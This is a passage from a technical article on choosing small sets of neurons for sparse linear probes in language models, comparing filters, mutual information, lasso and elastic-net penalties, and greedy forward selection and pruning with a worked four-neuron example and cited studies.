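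The densities in the formula are unknown. The traditional solution is to sort the activations into bins and count the labels in each bin. Ross shows that the result depends heavily on the bin size. With one example per bin, every neuron appears to determine the label, and with all examples in one bin, every neuron appears useless. The right size is somewhere in between and depends on the shape of the distribution. For two simulated datasets of 10,000 points each, the best bins held about 100 points in one case and about 600 in the other, and simple statistics of the data did not indicate which size to use.

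Ross avoids bins by looking at each example's neighbours. For example i, the method finds the distance to the q-th nearest example with the same label, where q is a small number such as 3, and counts how many examples with any label, $m_i$, lie within that distance. If n is the total number of examples and $n_i$ the number that share example i's label, the estimate is the average over all examples of

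$$\psi(n) - \psi(n_i) + \psi(q) - \psi(m_i)$$

where ψ, the digamma function, behaves much like a natural logarithm, so dividing by ln 2 gives bits. With balanced labels and a useless neuron, it takes about six neighbours to find three with the right label, and the terms roughly cancel. With a perfectly informative neuron the three nearest neighbours all share the label, and the result is about ln 2, or 1 bit.

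When Gurnee and colleagues used this estimator, it took 32 seconds on average, about 110 times as long as mean difference, and its F1 score with eight neurons was slightly lower, at 0.886 against 0.890. But the experiment was not a good test of what distinguishes mutual information, because the preliminary filter kept only neurons with large mean differences, which would have removed neurons like H, and the final classifier was linear. A linear probe gives H a weight of zero when H is its only input, so a method that ranks H first wastes a place in the support. Splitting each neuron into two inputs, its positive part and its negative part, would let a linear probe use H fully.

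### One-input probes

Another method fits a separate probe to each neuron and ranks the neurons by the minimum average negative log-likelihood each probe can reach, lowest first. This is the k-sparse objective with k = 1, so the top neuron is the exact solution of that problem on the examples used.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied the method at scale in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations using a large set of new units, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. To check whether their autoencoders had found recognisable concepts, they assembled 61 two-class tasks, including sentiment and language identification. For each task, they fitted a one-input probe to every latent and recorded the lowest loss. For both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the best latents beat the best single neurons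 in the layer output used to train the autoencoders. Part of such an advantage can arise by chance unless the result is confirmed on fresh examples, because the autoencoders had many thousands of latents to choose from, while GPT-2 small has 768 output neurons per layer.

Each fit takes little compute because it has only two parameters. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used the Newton–Raphson method, which repeatedly approximates the loss by a parabola and moves to its lowest point, usually needing only a handful of steps. Starting from a weight of zero, the first step has a predicted rise of $n r_j^2/2$ in the log-likelihood of all n examples, where $r_j$ is the correlation. For neuron A and 1,000 examples, the predicted rise is 100, and the full fit gains about 111. Ranking by correlation is therefore equivalent to ranking by one-input probes stopped after a single step, and it should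 differ from ranking by the full fits mainly for neurons with very lopsided or heavy-tailed activations.

Like correlation, one-input logistic probes miss H, because by symmetry the best weight is zero. A threshold does better, since calling every example with an activation above 1 positive is right 75% of the time. Guyon and Elisseeff describe ranking variables by the error rate of such thresholds, but note that this can't rank variables that all separate the classes perfectly. Logistic probes also have a problem in that case, because their weights grow without bound. Guyon and Elisseeff suggest ranking these variables by correlation instead, or by the gap between the closest examples of opposite classes.

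### When a ranking is optimal

A filter can select the best set of neurons when the neurons are normally distributed with the same variances in both classes and are independent of one another within each class. The separation of a set is then the sum of its members' separations, so the k neurons with the largest separations form the best set of size k. Guyon and Elisseeff give the equivalent result for Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical linear classifier.

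The independence has to hold within each class. Over the whole dataset, two good neurons will correlate simply because both respond to the concept. If each has a mean difference of 2 and independent noise of variance 1, they correlate at 0.5 over a balanced dataset, yet using both doubles the separation from 4 to 8. It would be a mistake to discard one as a duplicate because of that correlation.

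*Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition* (Toussaint, 1971) showed that the best set of features may not contain the best single feature, even when the features are independent within each class. For example, suppose three neurons meet this condition and are each either on or off. The first is on for 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones, the second for 80% and 5%, and the third for 71% and 1%. With balanced classes, their accuracies are 90%, 87.5% and 85%. The first two together reach 91.8%, the first and third 93.1%, and the second and third 94.1%. A filter that ranks neurons by their individual accuracy therefore picks the worst pair. The second and third neurons are so rarely on for negative examples that if either is on, the concept is very likely present. Each is also often on for positive examples that the other misses.

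There is also a statistical argument for filters that doesn't assume neurons are independent. Gemma's feedforward neurons form about 60 billion pairs, and a method that takes correlations into account has to learn something about them from a few thousand examples, while a filter estimates only one number per neuron. Guyon and Elisseeff describe this as accepting some bias in return for possibly much less variance. Fan and Fan prove that, as the number of examples grows, a suitable cut-off on the t statistic separates all the variables with a real mean difference from all the others with probability approaching 1. This holds even if the variables are correlated and their number grows much faster than the number of examples. The proof requires that only some variables differ in mean, that the smallest real difference isn't too small, and that extreme values are rare. Neurons like G would violate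 the last condition.

In this guarantee, an important variable means one with a non-zero mean difference. That definition excludes F, the most useful partner in the four-neuron example. In a language model it may exclude few other neurons, since random neurons often carry some information about a concept. Fan and Fan warn against keeping every variable that passes, because errors in thousands of estimated means add up, and a classifier that uses all the variables may do no better than chance.

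### Redundant neurons and hidden partners

In the four-neuron example, every filter ranks the neurons in the order A, B, E, F. The neurons have equal variances and bell-shaped activations, so all the scores depend only on the size of the mean difference. F scores zero on every filter, including mutual information with the label. With k = 2, the filters select the near-duplicates A and B, which have a separation of 1.01, instead of the best pair, E and F. Adding E as the third neuron brings the accuracy to 75%, well below the accuracy of the best set of three.

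Here the filter selects a redundant neuron, B, and misses a complementary one, F, which is useful only in combination with other neurons. Statisticians have long known about both problems, and *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) still gives the second as a reason not to rely on correlation screening alone.

More data doesn't help with complementarity. Dutta and Roy (2017), in *A note on marginal correlation based screening*, simulated regression problems in which they knew which variables mattered. In one, they chose the weights so that an important variable had no correlation with the target. A filter that kept the half of the variables most correlated with the target lost it in 44% to 62% of runs, about as often as random selection would. In another, every pair of variables had a correlation of only 0.1, and four important variables had weaker correlations with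 the target than the irrelevant variables did. With 100 examples and 200 variables, the filter dropped each of the four in 54% to 68% of runs. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 variables, it dropped each in 96% or 97% of runs, because better estimates of the correlations ranked the four below the irrelevant variables more reliably.

In the four-neuron example, a filter can at least detect E, but both partners can be nearly undetectable on their own. Hamilton's *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant* shows this for regression with two variables that have almost no correlation with the target but together predict it perfectly. For probes, the separation formula gives a milder example with two neurons whose mean differences are 0.1 and −0.1 and whose correlation within each class is 0.99. Each neuron alone gives 52% accuracy. Subtracting one from the other cancels nearly all the noise and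 raises accuracy to 76%.

Guyon and Elisseeff add a case where linear probes also fail. Suppose a concept is present exactly when one of two on-off neurons is on and the other is off. If all four combinations are equally common, neither neuron alone carries any information about the label, though together they determine it. Mutual information computed one neuron at a time misses this pair too, and a linear probe couldn't fully separate the two classes even if given both neurons.

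Only experiments can show how often real networks contain partners like E and F, but the average loss from ranking neurons one at a time seems small. In the experiments of Gurnee and colleagues, mean difference with eight neurons came, on average, within two points of the best method that fits neurons jointly. Redundancy looks easier to fix than complementarity, since one could go down the ranking and skip any neuron that correlates strongly, within each class, with one already chosen. In the four-neuron example, this rule skips B and chooses A and E, which raises the accuracy from 69% to 75%. But it would also reject F, which correlates as strongly with E as B does with A.

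## Selecting neurons with lasso and elastic-net probes

A filter scores each neuron alone, so it can't account for neuron B repeating neuron A, or neuron F canceling noise in neuron E. The lasso trains one probe on all the neurons together, with a penalty that drives most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero weights form the support, so the same computation selects the neurons and fits the probe.

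### The penalized loss

An unpenalized logistic probe minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the labels. The penalized versions minimize

$$L(w,b) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

Setting $\lambda_2 = 0$ gives the lasso, and setting $\lambda_1 = 0$ gives ridge. When both are positive, the penalty is the elastic net, which Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed for linear regression in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. The constant b is usually not penalized.

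The k-sparse objective counts the non-zero weights, and the lasso replaces that count with the sum of the weights' absolute values. This turns an NP-hard search into a problem where every local optimum is global. *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* describes how glmnet, a widely used package, solves it by cycling through the weights, adjusting each one while holding the others fixed, until they converge.

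Published penalty values are hard to compare. Many programs take C, which is $1/\lambda_1$, so a small C means a strong penalty. Some papers average the log-likelihood over the $n$ examples instead of summing it, which makes the penalty $n$ times as strong for the same $\lambda_1$.

### Why weights reach exactly zero

Suppose neuron j has a weight of zero and the probe gives example i a probability $p_i$. The log-likelihood gained per unit of weight, for a very small weight, is the size of

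$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)\,h_{ij}$$

The gain $|g_j|$ is large when the neuron's activations correlate with the errors that the probe still makes. The lasso adds a penalty of $\lambda_1$ per unit of absolute weight, however small the weight is. If $|g_j|$ is below $\lambda_1$, any nonzero weight would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so the best weight is zero. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) gives the matching conditions for regression, where the gain equals the penalty rate for every selected variable and is no larger than that rate for any rejected variable.

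Ridge adds a penalty of $\lambda_2 w_j^2$, which is negligible for a tiny weight. Any neuron with a non-zero $g_j$ therefore gets some weight, and in practice $g_j$ is non-zero for every neuron.

A single neuron with the loss $\tfrac12 w^2 - dw$ shows the difference between lasso and ridge. Without a penalty, the loss is smallest at w = d. A lasso penalty of 0.5 reduces the size of the weight by 0.5, stopping at zero, so d = 1.0 gives a weight of 0.5 and d = 0.3 gives a weight of zero. A ridge penalty with $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ halves the unpenalized weights, to 0.5 and 0.15.

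### The penalty path

At a very large $\lambda_1$, every weight is zero and the probe assigns every example the same probability $p$, the share of positives. Then $g_j$ equals $n\,p(1-p)\,d_j$, where $d_j$ is the neuron's mean difference, so as the penalty falls, the first neuron to enter is the one ranked highest by mean difference. With 1,000 balanced examples, neuron A would enter at a penalty of 250. The lasso's selections diverge from the filter's only after that, because $g_j$ now depends on the errors that remain after fitting the selected neurons.

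Statisticians call the sequence of solutions the lasso path. In linear regression, the weights change linearly with the penalty between changes of support. Zou and Hastie's paper builds on LARS, an algorithm that traces the whole path with about as much computation as one unpenalized fit. The logistic path is curved, so programs compute it at a grid of penalties, starting each fit from the previous solution.

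The four neurons make a path that one can work out by hand. Let S be their covariance matrix within each class and d the vector of mean differences, and minimize

$$\tfrac12\, w^\top S w - w^\top d + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Without the penalty, the minimum is the ideal linear rule. A lasso regression on the labels would pass through the same sequence of supports, at different penalty values. A and E enter when λ equals their mean differences, 1.0 and 0.9. After A enters, its weight is 1 − λ. B has a correlation of 0.9 with A, so B's remaining gain is 0.95 − 0.9(1 − λ), which doesn't reach λ until λ has dropped to 0.5. F has no mean difference, but its gain grows in magnitude with E's weight. This gain is negative, and its magnitude, 0.9(0.9 − λ), reaches λ at 0.43.

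| Penalty λ | A | B | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 1.74 | −1.26 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 4.74 | −4.26 |

With k = 2, the lasso selects A and E, which reach 75%. This is better than the 69% from A and B, which the filters choose, but worse than the 85% from E and F. With k = 3, the lasso adds B and stays at 75%, although A, E and F together would reach 87%.

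The lasso selects F late because F is useful only in proportion to E's weight, which the penalty keeps small. At λ = 0.5, E's weight is 0.4, compared with 4.74 in the ideal rule. More generally, two neurons that work by cancelling each other's noise need large weights of opposite sign, which the lasso penalizes heavily. But if we added a thousand neurons with no mean difference and no correlation to anything, every filter would score F the same as them, while the lasso, given enough data, would still select F fourth.

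### Reaching a chosen k

The lasso has no setting for k, so people usually search over the penalty, raising it when the support is too large and lowering it when the support is too small. This search can miss k because two neurons may enter at almost the same penalty, and because neurons can leave after entering. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) point out in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* that a neuron can do this more than once. The support for k = 10 therefore need not contain the support for k = 9.

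The next step is to discard the lasso's weights and refit the probe on the selected neurons without the penalty. At λ = 0.4, all four neurons in the example have nonzero weights, but the penalty shrinks those weights and accuracy is only 79%. Refitting the probe on the same four neurons raises it to 87%. Without the refit, a researcher could attribute the lower accuracy to the neurons when the penalty caused it.

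When the selected neurons separate the training classes perfectly, the refit needs a light ridge penalty to keep the weights finite. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, use this method to train probes that tell grammatical sentences from scrambled ones. They pool the output neurons of all layers, tune the lasso to leave between 0.01% and 0.5% of the weights non-zero, and refit with ridge. For comparison, they fit ridge probes to the same number of random neurons and average the results over 30 draws. Probes with only about ten lasso-selected neurons work well. The random sets also perform well above chance, but they fall further behind the lasso-selected sets as the number of neurons shrinks.

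*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) separates selection from classification differently. Its lasso selects from the 9,216 output neurons of BERT's 12 layers, but its ridge probe uses all 9,216 so that it can serve as a fixed reference for later interventions. The ridge probe's accuracy therefore describes BERT's outputs as a whole and doesn't show how well the selected neurons classify text on their own.

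When k is not fixed in advance, the standard choice is the $\lambda_1$ with the lowest error on held-out data. This choice is better suited to building a detector for a feature than to identifying which neurons encode it. *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008), a review, notes that the penalty that predicts best can leave irrelevant variables in the model alongside the relevant ones. It suggests using the lasso to shortlist variables, then a second step to estimate their weights and, if necessary, remove more variables. The BERT study instead chose its penalty so that selections made on different samples would agree, while keeping at least 50 neurons.

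### The elastic net and groups of neurons

Zou and Hastie list two weaknesses of the lasso as a selector. When there are more variables than examples, it can select no more variables than there are examples. It also tends to keep only one variable from a highly correlated group, without regard to which.

In the extreme case, two neurons have the same activations on every example. The lasso's loss is then the same however it divides a given weight between them, even if one neuron gets all of it. The solution isn't unique, and which neuron a program reports depends on incidental details such as the order of the columns. Adding a ridge term, however small, makes the two weights equal, because splitting a weight of 1 into two weights of 0.5 reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5.

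For neurons that are merely similar, Zou and Hastie prove a bound. In a regression with standardized variables, if two variables have weights of the same sign and correlate at ρ, the difference between their weights, divided by the sum of the absolute target values, is at most

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The square root is 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99. They use the term "grouping effect" for the tendency of such variables to enter or leave the model together. The ridge term also removes the cap on the number of variables, because it affects the fit in the same way as adding one artificial example per variable.

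Adding $\tfrac12\sum_j w_j^2$ to the loss in the four-neuron example shows the effect. A still enters at 1.0, but its weight grows half as fast and accounts for less of B's signal. B enters at 0.91, just ahead of E at 0.9, and F enters at 0.28. The order is now A, B, E, F, the same as for the filters, and the first two neurons are back to 69%. This requires a fairly strong ridge term. If its coefficient were below 0.8 instead of 1 (before the factor of ½), E would still enter before B.

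The change hurts someone building a two-neuron detector, who loses six points of accuracy, but helps someone listing the neurons that respond to the concept, because it adds B, which the lasso alone nearly leaves out. Zou and Hastie show that the elastic net for linear regression, after a rescaling that undoes its extra shrinkage, is equivalent to a lasso that divides every correlation between variables by $1+\lambda_2$. The ridge penalty alone therefore determines how much the correlations count. As it grows without limit, the elastic net becomes a filter, just as ridge regression does.

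### Ranking neurons by their weights

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) made early use of the elastic net on neurons. They studied recurrent networks, the predecessors of today's language models, with one trained to translate and the other to predict the next word. Their probes predicted properties such as a word's part of speech from the networks' output neurons. They chose the elastic net because they expected to find both single specialized neurons and groups of neurons that share a property.

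They picked the penalties from a grid, looking for values that left the probe's accuracy nearly intact. Part of the grid for English parts of speech looks like this:

| Lasso penalty | No ridge | Ridge 0.00001 | Ridge 0.001 | Ridge 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.01% | 94.01% | 93.71% | 80.51% |
| 0.00001 | 93.41% | 93.40% | 93.09% | 80.31% |
| 0.001 | 82.80% | 82.80% | 82.71% | 67.00% |
| 0.01 | 47.73% | 47.73% | 47.68% | 23.51% |

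They chose 0.00001 for both penalties, which lowered the score by 0.6 points. The drop to 47.7% at a lasso penalty of 0.01 was measured without refitting the probes, so it reflects both the loss of neurons and the shrinkage of the remaining weights.

With penalties this weak, few neurons drop out, so Dalvi and colleagues select neurons by ranking the weights. For each label, they sort the neurons by absolute weight and take the top ones until these account for a given percentage of the label's total absolute weight. To build the overall ranking, they start with the top neurons of every label at a small percentage, then raise the percentage in steps to 100%, appending any new neurons at each step.

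Ranking neurons by weight and ranking them by when they enter the path can give completely different orders. In the unpenalized row of the four-neuron table, E has about 47% of the total weight and F about 43%, so the ranking by weight is E, F, A, B, and the top two are the best pair. At λ = 0.45, the ranking by weight is A, E, B, F. Weak penalties do better here only because the example assumes that S and d are known. With more neurons than examples, infinitely many sets of unpenalized weights fit the training data equally well, and the penalty determines which set is chosen.

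Ranking neurons by weight also undervalues groups of neurons that carry the same signal. If ten neurons are identical, the ridge term splits the weight equally among them, and all ten can rank below a single neuron with a much weaker signal. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that hold 25% of the weight and report that names of months depend on a couple of neurons and nouns on dozens. Such counts depend partly on the penalties, since a stronger ridge penalty spreads the weight for the same signal over more neurons.

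Their tests of the ranking also show how much refitting a probe can raise its accuracy. When they kept the top 10% of the translation model's neurons and set the rest to zero, the existing probe's accuracy on English parts of speech fell from 93.5% to 69.8%, but a new probe trained on the same 10% reached 89.1%. With the bottom 10%, retraining raised accuracy from 15.8% to 80.6%, so even the lowest-ranked neurons held most of the information a probe needs. A simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag scored 91.6%, higher than both retrained probes.

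### Lasso probes for hallucination

Gao and colleagues used the lasso without a ridge term for their hallucination probes. They trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them, without retraining, on new TriviaQA questions and on three other sets, which covered web searches (NQ-Open), biomedicine (BioASQ) and made-up entities, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. They balanced true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. Each cell gives the accuracy with the lasso's neurons, then the accuracy with the same number of random neurons.

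| Model | Neurons used, per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
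| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

On the three sets of real questions, the neurons selected by the lasso outperform random sets of neurons in every model, by 7 to 20 points. The advantage on biomedical questions is good evidence that the probes learned more than patterns specific to TriviaQA. But random sets are a weak baseline. A comparison with the same number of neurons ranked by mean difference would have shown whether the lasso was needed.

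Accuracy varies most on the questions about invented entities, from 96.7% for the largest Llama model to 43.1% for the smallest. The smallest model's below-chance accuracy could mean that its probe learned something unrelated to fabrication, or only that its scores shifted on these unusual questions while the cut-off between "true" and "false" stayed the same. AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, would help to distinguish these explanations. Gao and colleagues use AUC when they apply the probes to the base models, the versions before instruction training, because activations shift between versions. In that test, all six probes beat chance on all three sets of real questions.

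Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 458,752 feedforward neurons, but the Mistral probe uses about 160 of them and the Llama probe about nine. This difference doesn't show that hallucination is more localized in Llama, because a separate search set each model's penalty, and the search also favored sets of neurons whose suppression did little harm.

The name "H-Neurons" also refers to two different sets. In the main text, Gao and colleagues use it for all neurons with non-zero weights, but in their detailed method, including the later experiments on behaviour, they keep only those with positive weights. The difference can be large for a detector. In the four-neuron example, F has a negative weight, and dropping it would cut the accuracy from 87% to 75%.

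Ridge would probably have selected different neurons. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and took the same number of neurons ranked highest by ridge weight, at most a quarter of the lasso's neurons were among them.

### When the lasso finds the right neurons

Statisticians have worked out when the lasso recovers the relevant neurons, meaning those with a non-zero weight in the ideal linear rule. Recovering these neurons is a different goal from finding the best set of size k. All four neurons in the example are relevant, so the lasso recovers the full set at any penalty below 0.43, even though it chooses the wrong pair and the wrong three at higher penalties.

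The condition follows from the shrinkage. Let R be the set of relevant neurons, $w^\star_R$ their ideal weights and s the signs of those weights. If the lasso selects exactly R, with the right signs, each relevant neuron must have a remaining gain equal to the penalty. With the quadratic loss this means

$$S_{RR}\,(w^\star_R - w_R) = \lambda s$$

where $S_{RR}$ holds the covariances among the relevant neurons. The missing weight $w^\star_R - w_R$ leaves an error that an irrelevant neuron j can pick up if it correlates with R. Its gain is $S_{jR}(w^\star_R - w_R)$, or $\lambda\,S_{jR}S_{RR}^{-1}s$, and it stays out only if this is no larger than λ. The penalty cancels, which leaves

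$$\left|\,S_{jR}\,S_{RR}^{-1}\,s\,\right| < 1$$

for every irrelevant neuron. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition and prove that, apart from a technicality at the boundary, the lasso finds the true support as the data grow if the condition holds and can't be relied on to find it otherwise. The numbers in $S_{jR}S_{RR}^{-1}$ are the coefficients one would get by predicting neuron j from the relevant neurons. An irrelevant neuron gets in when the relevant ones predict it too well, with coefficients that add up in the direction of the true weights.

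Zhao and Yu illustrate this with three variables and 1,000 examples. The first two variables are relevant and independent. The third is irrelevant but equals two thirds of the first plus two thirds of the second plus noise. When the true weights are 2 and 3, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so the condition fails, and the lasso selects the irrelevant variable first and never drops it. The two terms cancel if the true weights are −2 and 3, and the lasso then selects the right variables with a suitable penalty.

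Given enough data, lasso can exclude a near-copy of a single relevant neuron. If A were the only relevant neuron and B correlated with it at 0.9, the sum would be 0.9, which satisfies the condition. Neurons that mix several relevant ones are more likely to violate it. Zhao and Yu show that with q relevant variables, the condition holds if every correlation is below 1/(2q − 1) by some fixed proportion. For ten relevant neurons that limit is about 0.05, far below the correlations above 0.7 that are common among selected neurons in Gemma. The condition can hold at higher correlations if they follow a favourable pattern, but it rarely does in large problems. When Zhao and Yu drew covariance matrices at random, it held for all of those with 8 variables, one of them relevant, for 19.5% of those with 256 variables and 32 relevant, and for none with 64 relevant.

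Logistic probes need a similar condition. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) discusses a version for penalized estimators in general and describes it as easily violated. Even when the condition holds, the margin can be so small that it is hard to both select the right variables and estimate their weights well. The condition also protects only against false positives. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) notes that relevant variables must also have large enough true weights to avoid being missed.

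A lasso probe can predict well even when it selects the wrong neurons. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves for regression that the lasso's weights can still converge to the true ones when the condition fails. The false variables stay in the model, but their weights shrink towards zero. High test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a lasso probe has found the right neurons.

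### Why false neurons get in

The lasso can select irrelevant variables even when the variables are uncorrelated. Su and colleagues simulated 1,010 examples with little noise and 1,000 independent variables, 200 of which were relevant and had equally strong effects. Ordinary least squares ranked all 200 relevant variables first, but the lasso selected, on average, only about 32 of them before its first irrelevant one. By the time it had found all 200, about 15% of its selections were irrelevant. They prove that when the relevant variables make up a fixed share of the total, no choice of penalty avoids this trade-off between finding relevant variables and excluding irrelevant ones, even without noise.

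The cause is again shrinkage. The lasso gives each relevant variable too small a weight, so part of the variable's effect stays in the error. With many relevant variables, these leftover effects together act like noise, which some irrelevant variable will match by chance. Su and colleagues say that lasso-penalized logistic regression and ranking variables one at a time have the same problem. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights can avoid this problem when the effects are strong, because it doesn't shrink the weights it keeps.

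The lasso makes fewer false selections when few variables matter. With 250 noiseless examples and 1,000 variables, 18 of them relevant, it recovered the exact set in 75% of runs. With noise, about 13% of its selections were false by the time it had found all 18. A probe's risk of false selections therefore depends on how widely the concept is spread across neurons. When randomly chosen neurons do well, as they do for grammaticality, many neurons are probably relevant, and the lasso's list is likely to include some that are not.

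A recent simulation study seems to show the opposite. In *A simulation-based comparison of Boruta, LASSO, and Elastic Net for variable selection*, Arabi Belaghi, Yurekli and colleagues (2026) ran logistic regressions in 36 settings, most with 50 examples and far more than 50 variables. The lasso missed many relevant variables but had a low false-positive rate in almost every setting. The elastic net selected more of the relevant variables, but also more irrelevant ones.

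The two results are compatible because Arabi Belaghi and colleagues divide the number of false selections by the number of irrelevant variables, while Su and colleagues divide it by the total number of selections. With 10 relevant and 500 irrelevant variables, a false-positive rate of 2% means 10 false selections, which is at least half of all selections. Among Gemma's 348,160 feedforward neurons, a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand would produce about 35 falsely selected neurons, as many as Gao and colleagues' probe for that model contains.

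Zhao and Yu describe a remedy from earlier work on regression. It first runs the lasso with a penalty weak enough to keep all the relevant variables, even if some irrelevant ones remain. It then searches that short list with forward selection or an exhaustive comparison of subsets.

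## Greedy forward selection and iterative pruning

Greedy algorithms select neurons step by step instead of searching over sets of neurons. Forward selection starts with no neurons and adds the most useful one at each step, while iterative pruning starts with many and drops the least useful. Both stop at exactly k neurons, so reaching a chosen size doesn't require tuning a penalty. Neither method reverses an earlier step, even if it later turns out to be a mistake.

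### Forward selection

1. Start with an empty support.
2. For every neuron outside the support, fit a probe on the support plus that neuron.
3. Add the neuron whose probe gives the correct labels the highest log-likelihood, preferably on validation data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the support has k neurons.

Step 2 scores each candidate together with the neurons already chosen, so a near-duplicate of a chosen neuron adds little. In the four-neuron example, forward selection first picks A, which has a separation of 1.00. Adding B would then raise the separation by 0.01, E would raise it by 0.81 and F would not raise it, so the second pick is E. With k = 2, the search stops with A and E, which have a separation of 1.81 and an accuracy of 75%. The lasso selects the same pair. The best pair, E and F, has a separation of 4.26.

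Greedily choosing 50 of BERT's 768 output neurons takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probe fits. Stańczak and colleagues report 37,893, which is the count for 51 steps. In their experiments on English grammatical number, retraining the probe for every candidate set took several hours on one graphics card. Methods that train a single probe and reuse it for every set, including their own Bayesian one, took minutes or seconds. Greedily choosing ten of the 348,160 feedforward neurons in Gemma 3 4B would take about 3.5 million fits.

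*Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a faster method that tries only a random sample of candidates at each step. The sample size depends on how much worst-case quality the researcher will give up. At a loss of 10 percentage points, choosing 50 of 768 neurons means trying 36 candidates per step, or 1,800 fits in all. Each neuron is then tried only two or three times on average. A neuron like F, which looks useless until E joins the support, could easily be tried only before E is added.

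### Scoring candidates by the gradient

Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids most of the fits. It fits one probe on the current support and computes the gradient $g_j$ for every other neuron. This gradient is the same gain per unit of weight that decides when a neuron enters the lasso path. The algorithm then adds the neuron with the largest $|g_j|$, refits without a penalty, and repeats. Choosing 50 neurons takes 50 fits and 50 passes through the activations. The method comes from signal processing, where the target is a number. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2017) gives a general version that also covers logistic regression.

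Interpretability researchers still use greedy forward selection, though not always on neurons. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies a variant to vision-language models. The method takes the difference between a model's internal state for one concept and its average state for other concepts, then rebuilds that difference from directions associated with individual tokens. It adds one direction at a time and refits all the coefficients after each addition.

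The gradient ignores what the other weights could gain by readjusting once the candidate joins. For the quadratic loss of the four-neuron example, the true gain in separation from adding neuron j is

$$\frac{g_j^2}{v_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the part of the neuron's variance that the current support can't predict. After A and E are in, F has a gradient of −0.81 and a leftover variance of 0.19, so its true gain is 3.45. Now add a fifth neuron that is independent of the others and has a mean difference of 0.85. Its gradient is 0.85, slightly larger than F's in absolute value, but its leftover variance is 1 and its true gain only 0.72. Matching pursuit would take the fifth neuron third and reach 79% accuracy, whereas forward selection would take F and reach 87%.

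Zhu, Zhang and Xia (2025), in *Best Subset Selection*, recommend dividing by the leftover variance for this reason. They show that this adds little running time in linear regression, because the refit already requires most of the computation. For squared error, the criterion selects exactly the variable that forward selection would, although they present it as new. Their more useful contribution is using this rule, and a matching one for deletions, in other algorithms that had relied on the cruder scores.

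### Iterative pruning

1. Fit a probe on all the candidate neurons.
2. For each neuron, compute how much worse the best probe would be without it.
3. Drop the neuron that costs the least.
4. Refit the probe and repeat steps 2 and 3 until k neurons remain.

For squared error, step 2 needs only one fit rather than a separate fit for every neuron. Ament and Gomes (2021), in *On the Optimality of Backward Regression*, use the fact that dropping a neuron worsens the fit by its squared weight times its leftover variance, which is now the variance that the other neurons in the probe can't predict. In the four-neuron example, every neuron starts with a leftover variance of 0.19. Dropping A would reduce separation by 0.11, B by 0.01, E by 4.26 and F by 3.45, so B goes first. Without B, dropping A would reduce separation by 1.00, while the reductions for E and F stay the same. A therefore goes next,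 which leaves the best pair, E and F.

| k | Forward selection | Iterative pruning | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (1.00) | E (0.81) | A (1.00) |
| 2 | A, E (1.81) | E, F (4.26) | E, F (4.26) |
| 3 | A, E, F (5.26) | A, E, F (5.26) | A, E, F (5.26) |

Pruning finds the pair because it evaluates each neuron alongside every neuron it could be paired with. F is useful because it cancels noise in E, and E is in the set from the start. Forward selection has to evaluate F before it has added E, and F's value only shows at the third step, when A already fills one of the two places. Pruning, however, can miss the best single neuron. At k = 1 it has to drop either E or F, and it ends up with E because it has already discarded A, which is the best neuron on its own.

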